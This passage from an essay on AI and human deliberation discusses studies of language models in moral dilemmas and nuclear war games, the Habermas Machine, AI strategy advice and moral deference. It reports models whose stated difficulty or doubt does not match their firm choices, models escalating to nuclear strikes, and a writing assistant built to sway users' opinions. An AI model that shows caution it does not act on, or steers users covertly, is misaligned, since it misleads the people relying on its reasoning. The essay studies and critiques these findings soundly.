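| Claude | 4.60 | 2.06 | 5.61 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 5.20 | 2.93 | 5.42 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT | 5.37 | 2.62 | 4.88 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama | 3.60 | 1.60 | 3.80 | 5 of 15 |
| All four | 4.69 | 2.30 | 4.93 | 24 of 60 |

All four models rated the taboo choice easiest, as people do. But only GPT usually rated the tragic choice, which is between two sacred values, as the hardest. Claude rated it clearly easier than a choice between two ordinary values.

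The models answered on a sliding scale whose midpoint favoured neither option. They chose the midpoint in 31 of the 60 routine trials but in only 6 of the tragic ones. In 52 tragic trials they chose the option that protected people from immediate danger, either workplace safety or flood prevention. People split about evenly on the same tragic choices. The models were therefore least committed when little was at stake, and their difficulty ratings did not predict how firmly they chose. The paper's title compares this to crocodile tears, a feigned show of sorrow.

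Running one model 15 times is more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people, which weakens the comparison with people. A group of people can split evenly even if each of them would give the same answer every time. The order of the options may also have mattered. The safety option came first, and in the routine trials, where neither option was sacred, 26 of the 29 answers that took a side also favoured the first option. The paper does not mention swapping the order. The experiment still supports the modest conclusion that when a chatbot says a choice is difficult, the user learns little about how it reached its advice.

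Hubbard and colleagues suggest that models should warn users about moral ambiguity and perhaps give no recommendation. Withholding a recommendation would be abstention for a reason that Chow's rule does not account for. In the Ash Center's *Q & A*, Hubbard says that models which do answer should explain the trade-offs and the weights they give to different values. That seems the better proposal, because a person who faces a tragic choice still has to make it, and can dispute a stated weight more easily than a missing recommendation. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2026.

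### Time to refuse

Hannah Arendt, whose contrast between judging and calculating Weizenbaum borrowed, thought hesitation mattered for another reason. In *Thinking and Moral Considerations* (1971), she observed that thinking interrupts whatever a person is doing. A clerk stamping forms has to stop to ask what they are for. Arendt had attended the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps, and she concluded that he had been more thoughtless than monstrous. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she wrote that the people who refused to take part in such crimes had no better set of moral rules than anyone else. They asked whether they could live with themselves afterwards, and decided they could not.

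Historians have challenged Arendt's account of Eichmann. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on his writings and recorded conversations from Argentina to argue that he was a convinced Nazi who had thought about what he was doing. If Stangneth is right, thinking does not reliably stop people from doing terrible things. But Arendt's point about the people who refused does not depend on Eichmann, and someone who never pauses over an order still has no opportunity to reject it.

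The Humanist's *Losing Our Minds* applies this idea to software that offers an answer before its user has thought about the question. The essay argues that someone who is never allowed to wait can only approve the software's answer, and it asks for a right to hesitate. It offers no evidence that shorter pauses weaken responsibility, and it overstates its case on small matters, since a driver who dislikes the suggested route can turn off at the next junction. The argument is much stronger for irreversible actions.

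### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

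Nobody can know whether Petrov saved the world, as people often say he did. His job was to report an attack, and the decision to retaliate belonged to others, who might have had doubts of their own. The case also does not prove that hesitation is generally the safer policy, because there has been no real attack to show whether a hesitant officer would dismiss a true warning.

Petrov's decision is also a poor example of human judgement beating calculation. Suppose, using invented figures, that the warning system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and the United States would attack on one night in 100,000. There would then be about 100 false alarms for every real one. A program that used these figures, and took into account that a real attack would probably involve hundreds of missiles, would have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. The warning system was wrong because it did not take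 into account how rare an attack was or how large one would probably be.

The case does show why a gap between warning and response matters. An automatic system can report an attack with confidence and be wrong. If the Soviet system could also have launched the missiles, nobody would have had time to find out that clouds had caused the false alarm.

### Language models in war games

In simulations, researchers have since given language models more authority than Petrov had. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for invented countries while another model worked out the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated, although they chose peaceful actions more often and nuclear strikes were rare. A policy brief from HAI, Stanford University's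 AI institute, adds that the most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive, but the models in both studies are now old.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

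In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which in this simulation meant striking military targets. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions or withdrawal, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent de-escalate only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game it played against another model. When the game had to end within 12 to 20 turns, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games. This resembles the board's calculation. Just before the final turn, waiting can no longer bring new information or a better position, so a player has no reason to keep waiting. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of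 the stories that came with them, some of which involved a leader who feared a first strike or the overthrow of the government.

Some models expressed doubt without acting on it. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underweighting the risk of further escalation, but it threatened to destroy the enemy's major cities on the same turn. This is one example from about 780,000 words of output, but it matches the pattern in *Crocodile Tears*. A commander who read only the written reasoning might have expected more caution.

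The game's rules encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won outright. In one scenario, the models were told, "The side that hesitates faces total annihilation." People who play strategy games also launch nuclear missiles they would never launch in real life, and Payne had no people play this game for comparison. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the paper had not gone through peer review.

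*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises another rule. Once a side took any nuclear step, the simulation sometimes replaced its choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and never with a milder one. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme option. The post also points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions. The 95% figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, so it is a poor guide to how often a model would recommend one.

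Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios involving real countries, shuffling the options each time. They also varied the wording and the country, which gave them about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear strikes most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

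The models almost never refused to answer. GLM, which gave the most unusable answers, refused 5 times in roughly 47,600. The researchers asked for a recommendation from a fixed list, so this doesn't prove that the models would never object. But an organisation that counts on its AI adviser to refuse a nuclear question should first test whether it does.

A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An operator could run the model five times and pass the question to people unless all five answers matched. This would be a crude form of abstention, and it would send 57% of these prompts to people. Five matching answers could still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

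Small changes in presentation also affected the advice. Jensen and colleagues found that three models recommended nuclear options more often when given extra sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike. That might be a reasonable response to a graver threat. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had models decide whether to launch a nuclear attack on an enemy that cannot retaliate. Some recommended the attack far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This is harder to defend, because the attack would kill the same people whichever language the model used, so the difference cannot come from weighing what the attack would destroy.

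These experiments are good evidence that nobody should treat one answer from one model as considered advice in a crisis. They are weaker evidence that AI makes war more likely, because they do not show how an AI adviser's recommendation would affect a human leader's decision. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that simulations are most useful for exploring how a crisis might develop. Planners can do that in peacetime, when they have time to question the results.

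### What delay costs

Petrov's story is easy to remember because people can imagine the war he may have prevented. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new drugs for the US government, is famous for a similar reason. In 1960 and 1961 she repeatedly asked for more evidence that thalidomide was safe, which kept it off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. The people who die because someone waited too long are usually harder to identify.

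Doctors began testing streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, on heart attack patients in 1959. In *Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Trials for Myocardial Infarction*, Lau and colleagues (1992) combined the trials in the order in which researchers had run them. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the combined results already showed that the drug saved lives. Researchers ran another 25 trials with more than 34,000 patients, many of whom went without the drug to provide a comparison, and the estimate hardly changed. This is easier to see in hindsight, because single trials had produced conflicting results and few people were combining them at the time. But on the combined evidence, much of the later waiting added little information while patients went without a drug that saved lives, and a system that updated the total after every trial could have shown this.

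Delay by the health board would do the same kind of hidden harm. If the model is right, each month the unit stays open adds about a twelfth of a case of serious harm and costs about £167,000. The parents of a baby harmed during an audit would probably never learn that an earlier vote might have prevented it, whereas everyone in the town would know who had closed the unit. A chair who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to request another report, whether or not it could change her mind. She can guard against this by saying in advance what finding would change her vote and when she will stop waiting.

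Some decisions leave no time to wait. A car's airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, before the driver can react, so requiring human approval would make nobody safer. People can still deliberate beforehand, when they decide how severe a crash must be to set off the airbag, and afterwards, when they see how it performed. After airbags killed children in minor crashes in the 1990s, American regulators allowed manufacturers to make the bags less forceful.

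This works for airbags because crashes are common and engineers can learn from them. Nobody could correct a nuclear launch system in the same way. A leader who believes missiles are on their way also has only minutes to think, but this shortage of time depends partly on earlier decisions about weapons. A country that keeps some of its missiles on submarines can still retaliate after an attack, so its leader can wait to see whether the warning is real.

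## How detours in deliberation change the question

Extra time helps only if people use it, for example to gather information or to let their minds wander from the subject and return with a different question. In the hypothetical maternity-unit case, the health board is deciding whether to close the unit or keep it open when a member asks whether it could stay open for low-risk births only.

Suppose the 500 births divide as follows. These figures are also invented.

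| | Births a year | Serious harm per 1,000 at the unit | Serious harm per 1,000 at the larger hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 300 | 2 | 2 |
| Higher risk | 200 | 12 | 7 |

The totals match the model's forecasts of 3 cases of harm a year if the unit stays open and 2 if it closes. The member's plan would result in 0.6 cases a year at the unit and 1.4 at the larger hospital. The total of 2 is the same as with closure, but 300 families would keep their short journey. If the plan saves £0.5 million a year instead of £2 million, it scores 0.8 for safety, 0.62 for access and 0.45 for cost on the board's scales.

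With the original weights, the plan scores 0.66, so closing still wins with 0.71. But if the board keeps safety at 0.5 and moves weight from cost to access, the plan overtakes closing once the weight on access reaches about 0.26. The plan also beats keeping the whole unit open at every weight the board could then give to access. On these figures, no member should vote to keep the whole unit open, which is the option they had been arguing about.

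A language model could also have suggested the plan if someone had asked it for alternatives instead of a comparison. So far the member has only added an option, but deliberation can also change what she wants an option to achieve.

### Dewey's dramatic rehearsal

The American philosopher John Dewey described this kind of change in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). He called deliberation a "dramatic rehearsal", in the imagination, of the different things a person might do. It begins when something blocks what the person was already doing. For example, a nurse who has worked nights for years and now has a baby is used to going to the ward but also wants to be at home, so she stops and pictures each course in turn. She can imagine resigning and still decide against it.

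Dewey thought people start deliberating because they want things they cannot have together, and he described a choice as "a unified preference out of competing preferences". He also thought that rehearsing a choice in imagination teaches people about themselves, because they react to imagined scenes much as they react to real ones. If the nurse dreads the ward even when she imagines nights on which the baby sleeps soundly, the baby was not her main trouble. Her question then becomes whether to go on nursing, rather than whether to change shifts.

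A new aim is not always a better one. In value capture, for instance, a simple number replaces people's original aims. Dewey's test was whether a choice does justice to all the competing desires or lets one crowd out the rest. Skipping the opera to reach a step target would fail this test. Dewey also warned against the opposite fault of enjoying reflection so much that one becomes afraid to decide.

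### Deliberation and bookkeeping

Dewey contrasted this account with the utilitarian idea that people deliberate by adding up future pleasures and subtracting future pains. He thought deliberation was no more like that calculation than an actor in a play is like a clerk entering sums in a ledger.

Dewey argued that people cannot calculate how much pleasure a choice will bring, because their enjoyment depends on their mood and circumstances when the result arrives, and they control neither. A hungry man may order three courses and be full after the first. Dewey also argued that calculating this way means taking a person's character for granted. A kind man counts other people's pain against an action. Dewey asked why he should not harden himself until their pain no longer troubled him, or even train himself to enjoy it. If only the man's own balance of pleasure matters, the calculation gives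 him no reason to refuse.

The first argument mostly doesn't apply to modern optimisation, which need not count pleasures. The board's model counts cases of harm, minutes and pounds, none of which depends on anyone's mood. The second argument still applies, because an optimiser takes its objective function as given, as the calculating man does his tastes. Engineers can let a system revise its objective, but they then have to give it a standard for judging the revisions. *Human Nature and Conduct* describes rational deliberation as thinking that "flexibly remakes old aims and habits". A search with a fixed objective cannot do that, however many options it examines.

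Dewey went too far when he claimed, in the chapter on calculation in *Human Nature and Conduct*, that the purpose of foresight is to learn the meaning of what one is doing now, not to predict the future. Parents in the town want to know how many babies will come to harm, and they would be right to distrust a board that didn't want to know. Dewey's own advice also depends on prediction, because he wanted people to compare what they had expected with what happened and learn from the difference which of their habits had misled them.

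### Blumenberg's pensiveness

For Dewey, deliberation is a search for a way to act, but the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg defended thinking that may never lead to an action. He called man "the creature who hesitates" in "Pensiveness", a 1980 prize acceptance speech reprinted in the Princeton German Department's *Blumenberg's Moment*. He said that a pensive person is free to digress, whereas people imagine thought as the shortest line from a problem to its solution.

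Blumenberg illustrated this with a fable by Aesop. An old man who has carried a bundle of sticks a long way throws it down and calls for Death. When Death comes and asks what he wants, the old man asks for help lifting the bundle onto his back again. According to Blumenberg, putting the load down gave the man time to catch his breath, look around and see what it would mean to be free of the load for good. The traditional moral is that everyone loves life, even in misery. Blumenberg thought this true but disappointing, because it cuts short the thinking the story started.

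Blumenberg discusses detours in a later book, *Care Crosses the River*, and not in the speech. *Paradigms for a Metaphorology and Care Crosses the River*, a review of two translations, quotes his claim that "only by taking detours can we exist". Hennig (2014), in *Zur Philosophie des Umwegs bei Ernst Bloch*, an essay on another philosopher of detours, opens with a second line from the book, which says that there is only one shortest way between a start and a destination but endlessly many detours. Travellers who all take the shortest way will therefore pass the same places.

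In his speech, Blumenberg said that hesitation could have a value quite different from that of weighing options. He did not argue that pensive people make better decisions, and he did not want philosophers to have to promise results. If hesitation has such a value, someone who hands every decision to a machine may lose something by giving up these hours of wandering thought. A person who judges procedures only by results will want to know whether these detours ever improve decisions.

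### When a detour pays

A woman on holiday knows a café where dinner is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. She has never tried the restaurant, where dinner could be worth anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and will be equally good every night. If she has only one night left, she should go to the café, because 0.6 is higher than the restaurant's expected value of 0.5.

If she has ten nights, the café every night gives her 10 × 0.6 = 6.0. Alternatively, she can try the restaurant on the first night and then go to whichever place is better. With probability 0.6 the restaurant is worse than the café, and she returns to a dinner worth 0.6. With probability 0.4 it is better, and its average value is then 0.8. Each later night is therefore worth:

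0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

Her ten nights are worth 0.5 + 9 × 0.68 = 6.62. Trying the restaurant lowers the value of the first night by 0.1 and raises the value of each later night by 0.08, so it is worthwhile if she has at least three nights.

Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration (trying something new) and exploitation (using what one already knows). James March, who brought the terms into management research in 1991, warned that organisations tend to explore too little because the rewards of exploring come later and are less certain. An optimiser can do the woman's calculation as well as she can, so it can take such detours deliberately.

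The woman can at least tell a good dinner from a bad one. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied a harder problem, in which choosing the options with the best scores leads the search away from its goal. They had a computer breed programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version kept the programs whose robots finished nearest the exit and made varied copies of them. The other ignored the exit and kept the programs whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had. Each run could test up to 250,000 programs.

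In the easier maze both methods always succeeded, but the search for novelty needed about 18,000 tests on average and the search for the exit about 56,000. The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit. A robot that drove into one got a good score, and it could reach the exit only by first moving away from it and scoring worse. The search for novelty solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, the search for the exit in 3, and choosing programs at random in 4.

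Detours helped little when Lehman and Stanley removed the outer wall of the harder maze. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could always find somewhere new by driving off into empty space. The search for the exit succeeded in 2 of 100. The researchers had also decided in advance that novelty meant finishing in a new place, and they still used the exit to recognise success. The experiment shows that a machine can benefit from detours when people have limited the space it can explore.

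It could also fail 250,000 times with almost no consequences. A health board cannot repeatedly close a maternity unit to see what happens, so it has to explore most of its detours by imagining or modelling them.

### Business strategies and theories ahead of the data

Companies have a similar difficulty, since a firm may get only one attempt at a strategy and its rivals respond to it. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that valuable new strategies often rest on beliefs that the existing data do not support. Their main example is the Wright brothers. Before 1903, respected scientists doubted that people would fly in machines heavier than air, and many crashes supported their view. The brothers had a theory that divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and they used it to decide which experiments to run. Felin and Holweg also imagine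 a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633. It would presumably have answered that the earth does not move round the sun, because most of its texts agreed with Galileo's opponents.

This is a good reason not to treat a model's verdict on an unusual plan as final, but it is less clear that this separates people from machines. The Wrights had some supporting data, since they knew that birds fly and that others had already glided. Their theory then led them to build a wind tunnel and produce more. A model connected to a laboratory could also propose a theory and test it. People also remember the stubborn inventors who were right, but many others held theories against the evidence and lost their money, so an investor who backed everyone with that attitude would do badly.

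Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, compared models with people directly. They randomly chose ten business plans, five accepted and five rejected, from the usable applications to a European programme for new companies, and had GPT-3.5 write a version of each. The AI plans attracted at least as much interest from investors as those of the accepted entrepreneurs. In a second study, models' ratings of plans from a start-up competition tended to agree with those of experienced investors.

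GPT-3.5 is now very old, and later models presumably write better plans. But a plan that interests investors may not lead to a successful company, and if Felin and Holweg are right, investors are likely to undervalue the strangest good ideas. A model whose ratings match investors' may have the same bias. The AI plans were also versions of plans entrepreneurs had already submitted, so the experiment is better evidence that models can develop a business idea than that they can find one.

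The same paper gives an example of a useful detour. The researchers told GPT-4 about a business school's plan to spend a billion-dollar gift on technology and entrepreneurship, and asked it to argue against the plan. The model produced 15 objections, including that a course built on current trends might soon be out of date. A junior employee might need days to produce such a list and might be afraid to show it to the dean.

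### Whether AI advice makes strategies alike

Advice can be good for a single firm but bad for a group of firms if they all follow it. If five bakeries in a town ask the same model how to grow and all get the same advice, to sell expensive sourdough, each would benefit more from following it if the other four didn't.

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, gave models seven common business dilemmas and varied the company facing them. Whatever the company, the models mostly recommended standing out rather than competing with a standard product, helping workers rather than replacing them, and favouring the long term over the short term. Levina writes that across thousands of simulations the models chose the same fashionable strategies almost every time. The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study, *AI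 Strategy Consulting*, reports that a detailed description of the company reduced the bias only modestly.

If most companies should think long term, a model is right to recommend it to most of them. It is more worrying that the facts about a company changed the advice so little, since a firm that will soon run out of cash needs a short-term plan. But human consultants also spread management fashions, so AI will make companies more alike only if its advice varies less than the advice it replaces.

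*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ideas from separate sessions with a model tend to vary less than ideas from separate people. Asking a different model may not help much. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes an "Artificial Hivemind" effect that Jiang and colleagues found in 2025, in which models repeated themselves on open-ended questions and the similarity between different models was even stronger. In *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas still resembled one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

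*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports more hopeful results for product ideas. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, and combining models from different companies increased the variety. As the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, they came to cover almost as wide a range as people's ideas, although models rarely reached some areas that people had explored. A thousand ideas from a model cost very little, so a firm willing to generate that many can recover much of the lost variety. But a manager who takes the first answer gets none of this benefit, and her competitors may well be getting the same answer.

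These studies measure what models propose rather than what companies do, so they do not show that strategies have already become more alike. In the product study, an AI system was particularly good at increasing variety when people first identified unmet needs and the system then looked for solutions. This suggests a way to divide the work, with people changing the question and AI searching for answers to it.

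### Detours that nobody can take for someone else

This evidence is consistent with machines proposing questions. The health board could learn from a model that it should be asking about low-risk births, and a model can list needs that customers have not mentioned. Detours that serve a search can come from anyone, and a machine can often supply them more cheaply than a person. This does not hold for detours in which people form their own aims.

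Suppose a man inherits his father's workshop and asks an AI system what to do with it. The system suggests selling it, renting it out or turning it into a flat. While he clears it out over several weekends, he mends a broken chair, then another, and finds that he wants to make furniture. A very good system might have predicted this from his messages. But if it had told him on the first day, he would have known that he was going to want this without wanting it yet. He came to want it by spending those weekends in the workshop. As in Chang's account of commitment, predicting the change does not bring it about.

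This limit applies to human advisers as well as machines, since even his wisest friend could not have spent the weekends for him. It does not affect most everyday decisions. A person who needs a new boiler, for example, already knows what they want and can accept a recommendation.

A defender of the results premise can answer that aims often form after a decision. If the system had told the man to keep the workshop, and he had obeyed and come to love the work, the result would have been the same. This reply is fair when people can change course later. Children often come to enjoy an instrument their parents chose for them. The reply is weaker when a decision removes the chance to find out, as selling the workshop would have. A system that scores the options by what he wants today would probably have told him to sell.

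A health board could spend a month discovering its own values and still misjudge the town's. If people have to take part in deliberation to form an aim, those who will have to make the longer journey have a claim to take part too, and surveying what they already think would not be enough.

### Conversation with a machine

People rarely form their aims alone. A friend may ask the nurse over dinner whether she would miss the ward, and the question may help her more than a week of private thought. If a conversation with a friend can start to change a person's aims, a conversation with a machine probably can too.

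The best-known experiment on this is a study by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). They built a system at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people could reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had four steps:

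1. Each member of a group privately wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes, and showed the group the leading statements.
4. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised one.

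Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided after the process. The machine's successful statements accommodated dissenting views as well as the majority's.

A preference of 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Still, the study shows that people can read a machine's account of their disagreement, object to it, and then change their position, so deliberation with a machine can involve more than receiving an answer. The fourth step matters most here because the members had to work out what the statement had missed, which the machine could not do for them.

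The study is weaker evidence that machines help people to form aims. The researchers set each question, so a group that was asked about the voting age could not decide that its real concern was how schools teach politics. The system was also designed to find a statement that members would rank highly. A statement can win broad support because it expresses what people have come to care about or because it is too vague to offend anyone, and the ratings alone do not show which. The participants also never talked to one another, as neighbours at a town meeting would.

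Later work has been cautious about what such tools are for. In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud point out that people's preferences depend partly on the setting in which someone asks for them. They think AI can help a group discover where it might agree, but they warn against treating its output as binding. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found them less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people.

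A conversation can also steer people instead of helping them to think. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side argued for that side more often, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had also moved towards it. Taking part is therefore not enough to make an aim one's own, since these people wrote the words themselves but the direction came from the researchers.

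Friends steer people too, so this danger does not rule out machine advisers. A person can guard against it by looking at the matter again without the adviser. The nurse, for example, might spend a few more nights on the ward before she decides. A fairer test of the Habermas Machine would let groups replace the question they were given, then ask them months later, without the machine, whether they still thought the new question was the right one.

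## Deferring to a machine on moral questions

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a plan is wrong can accept its answer, whereas a nurse who talks over her future with one still has to find out what she wants. People often defer like this on other subjects. A patient takes a blood pressure tablet because her doctor recommends it, and nobody expects her to understand the chemistry. It would seem stranger if she gave up meat because a friend told her that eating it was wrong, and then couldn't explain why when her family asked.

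The difference is puzzling if moral questions have right answers, because some people are then probably better than others at finding them, and it should make sense to rely on those people. The philosopher Sarah McGrath discussed this problem in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). "Pure" excludes cases in which the friend simply knows more facts. A shopper who avoids a brand because a friend has seen inside its factory is deferring about the factory, and few people would find that odd.

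### Understanding, checking and the risk to others

The British philosopher Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that deference gives a person a moral verdict without an understanding of the reasons for it. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what to think about a similar case, such as leather shoes. Someone who only took a friend's word for it can do neither. Hills thinks this matters because acting well includes responding to the reasons that make an action right and being able to justify it to other people. Medicine is different, since a blood pressure tablet works whether or not the patient understands it.

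Hills's answer allows for advice. If the friend describes how farmers keep pigs, and the woman sees for herself that this is wrong, she has learned from her friend without deferring.

McGrath points out that moral expertise is hard to check. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but to check whether a friend is usually right about ethics, a person has to use her own moral judgement, which she hoped to improve on by asking. McGrath also sees the oddness of moral deference as a challenge to people who believe in objective moral facts, because they have to explain why experts on those facts are so hard to recognise.

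David Enoch defends deference in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). In a case like his, a citizen has supported several of his country's wars and regretted it each time, while a friend opposed them from the start. The government now proposes another war, which he thinks is justified and she thinks is wrong. Enoch holds that the citizen should defer to his friend if she is more likely to be right, because otherwise he would be risking other people's lives to protect his own moral independence.

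Suppose the citizen is right about such questions 70% of the time and his friend 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Only the friend is right in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, and only the citizen in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. When they disagree, the friend is right 24 times out of 38, or 63% of the time. Deferring in these cases cuts the citizen's risk of supporting the wrong side from 63% to 37%.

Enoch accepts that the citizen lacks something if he never sees why the war is wrong. Enoch can agree with Hills about what the citizen loses by deferring and still think deferring is worth it when a mistake would make strangers suffer. That seems right for a vote on a war, but it is less convincing for a woman deciding whether to forgive her brother, because much of the value of forgiving him depends on her own reasons for doing it.

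### Whether anyone can know that an AI is the better judge

Enoch's argument can apply to a machine adviser if there is some reason to think the machine is more reliable than the person deferring to it. If the citizen's friend were right only 60% of the time, deferring to her would raise his risk of supporting the wrong side from 39% to 61%.

The citizen has some evidence about his friend's judgement, because he later came to agree with her about the earlier wars. A user could test an AI adviser in the same way by writing down his own verdict on each dilemma, asking the AI for one, and returning to both a month later. He could also ask it about several hundred cases in an afternoon, far more than most friends would answer, and change the names or the wording to see whether the answers change. If the AI condemns a lie told by Anna and excuses the same lie told by Ahmed, at least one of those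 answers is wrong. Such tests can expose an unreliable adviser, but an AI that answers consistently might still make the same mistake every time.

An AI's ability in other subjects is also weak evidence that its moral advice is good. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, argue that greater intelligence does not necessarily make a system more moral. A swindler who studies accountancy, for example, may only become better at swindling. Delphi, the system trained on people's moral verdicts, also showed that an AI can agree with people on ordinary cases and still give terrible answers to unusual ones.

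Even the month's wait may not help. By then the user may agree with the AI because it influenced him, and he would count his agreement as a success for the AI. The company may also have replaced the model, so his record describes a system he can no longer use.

Enoch's argument therefore supports deferring to an AI only if the AI is more likely to be right and others would suffer from a mistake. People will seldom know that the AI is more likely to be right. The best exceptions are cases in which someone has a particular reason to distrust her own judgement. A head teacher who has to decide whether to expel a close friend's son knows that she is a poor judge of the case. An AI with no ties to the family might well do better, but so might a deputy who has never met them.

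### Two designs for a moral adviser

Philosophers were proposing artificial moral advisers before chatbots could hold a useful conversation about ethics. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed a system that starts from the user's own principles. Erler and Müller (2025) explain in *AI as IA* that it would work out what those principles imply, using far more information than a person can process, and then suggest what to do. A related proposal by Savulescu and Maslen includes monitoring the user's body and surroundings so the system could warn her about likely biases.

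In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) wanted the user to do more of the thinking. Their system would ask questions, as Socrates did, and the user would reach the verdict. It might ask what the user means by a word, whether a claim is true, or whether the conclusion follows.

Suppose a man promised his mother he would never move her into a care home. She now falls when she is alone, and he wonders whether he must keep his promise. He has told the first adviser that promises bind him unless keeping them would put someone in danger. The adviser finds out how often people in her condition are seriously injured at home, and advises him to break the promise. The second adviser asks what his mother was afraid of when she made him promise. He remembers that her sister spent two years in a home without visitors, and realises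 that his mother was mainly afraid he would stop visiting her.

The first adviser applies the man's own principles, perhaps more consistently than he would. He can also follow the steps from his principle to the advice, so he need not be as ignorant of the reasons as the woman who gave up meat. But the adviser does not check whether the principle is good. If a landlord thinks he owes nothing to foreign tenants, it would give him expert help in mistreating them. The adviser also makes a moral judgement of its own if it decides that a 10% chance of a broken hip counts as "danger", although the man may think the judgement was his.

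Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that designers could consult a group of moral experts, who might set limits on what the landlord can ask for. The system would then rely on more than the user's principles. Somebody would also have to choose the experts, which brings back McGrath's difficulty.

The second adviser keeps the man involved and can change his question, as a good friend might, but it does less to stop him from deceiving himself. If he mainly wants his weekends back, he may answer each question in whatever way leads to the care home, and finish more confident than he began. The adviser also influences him through its choice of questions. If it had asked about his own health, he might never have thought about his aunt. Enoch's argument is strongest when the man is about to do something seriously wrong, because an adviser that only asked questions would then be putting his moral development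 ahead of his mother's welfare.

With either design, a company might also program the adviser to favour its own interests or those of its business partners, as Erler and Müller warn. The man's adviser might, for instance, come from a firm that owns care homes. Erler and Müller suggest certifying advisers, as Norway's financial sector has begun to do for automated financial advice, and requiring every adviser to justify its recommendations in detail. Certifiers could test whether a system reasons carefully, but it could still start from a bad principle, and justifications protect only the users who evaluate them.

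### High ratings and low trust

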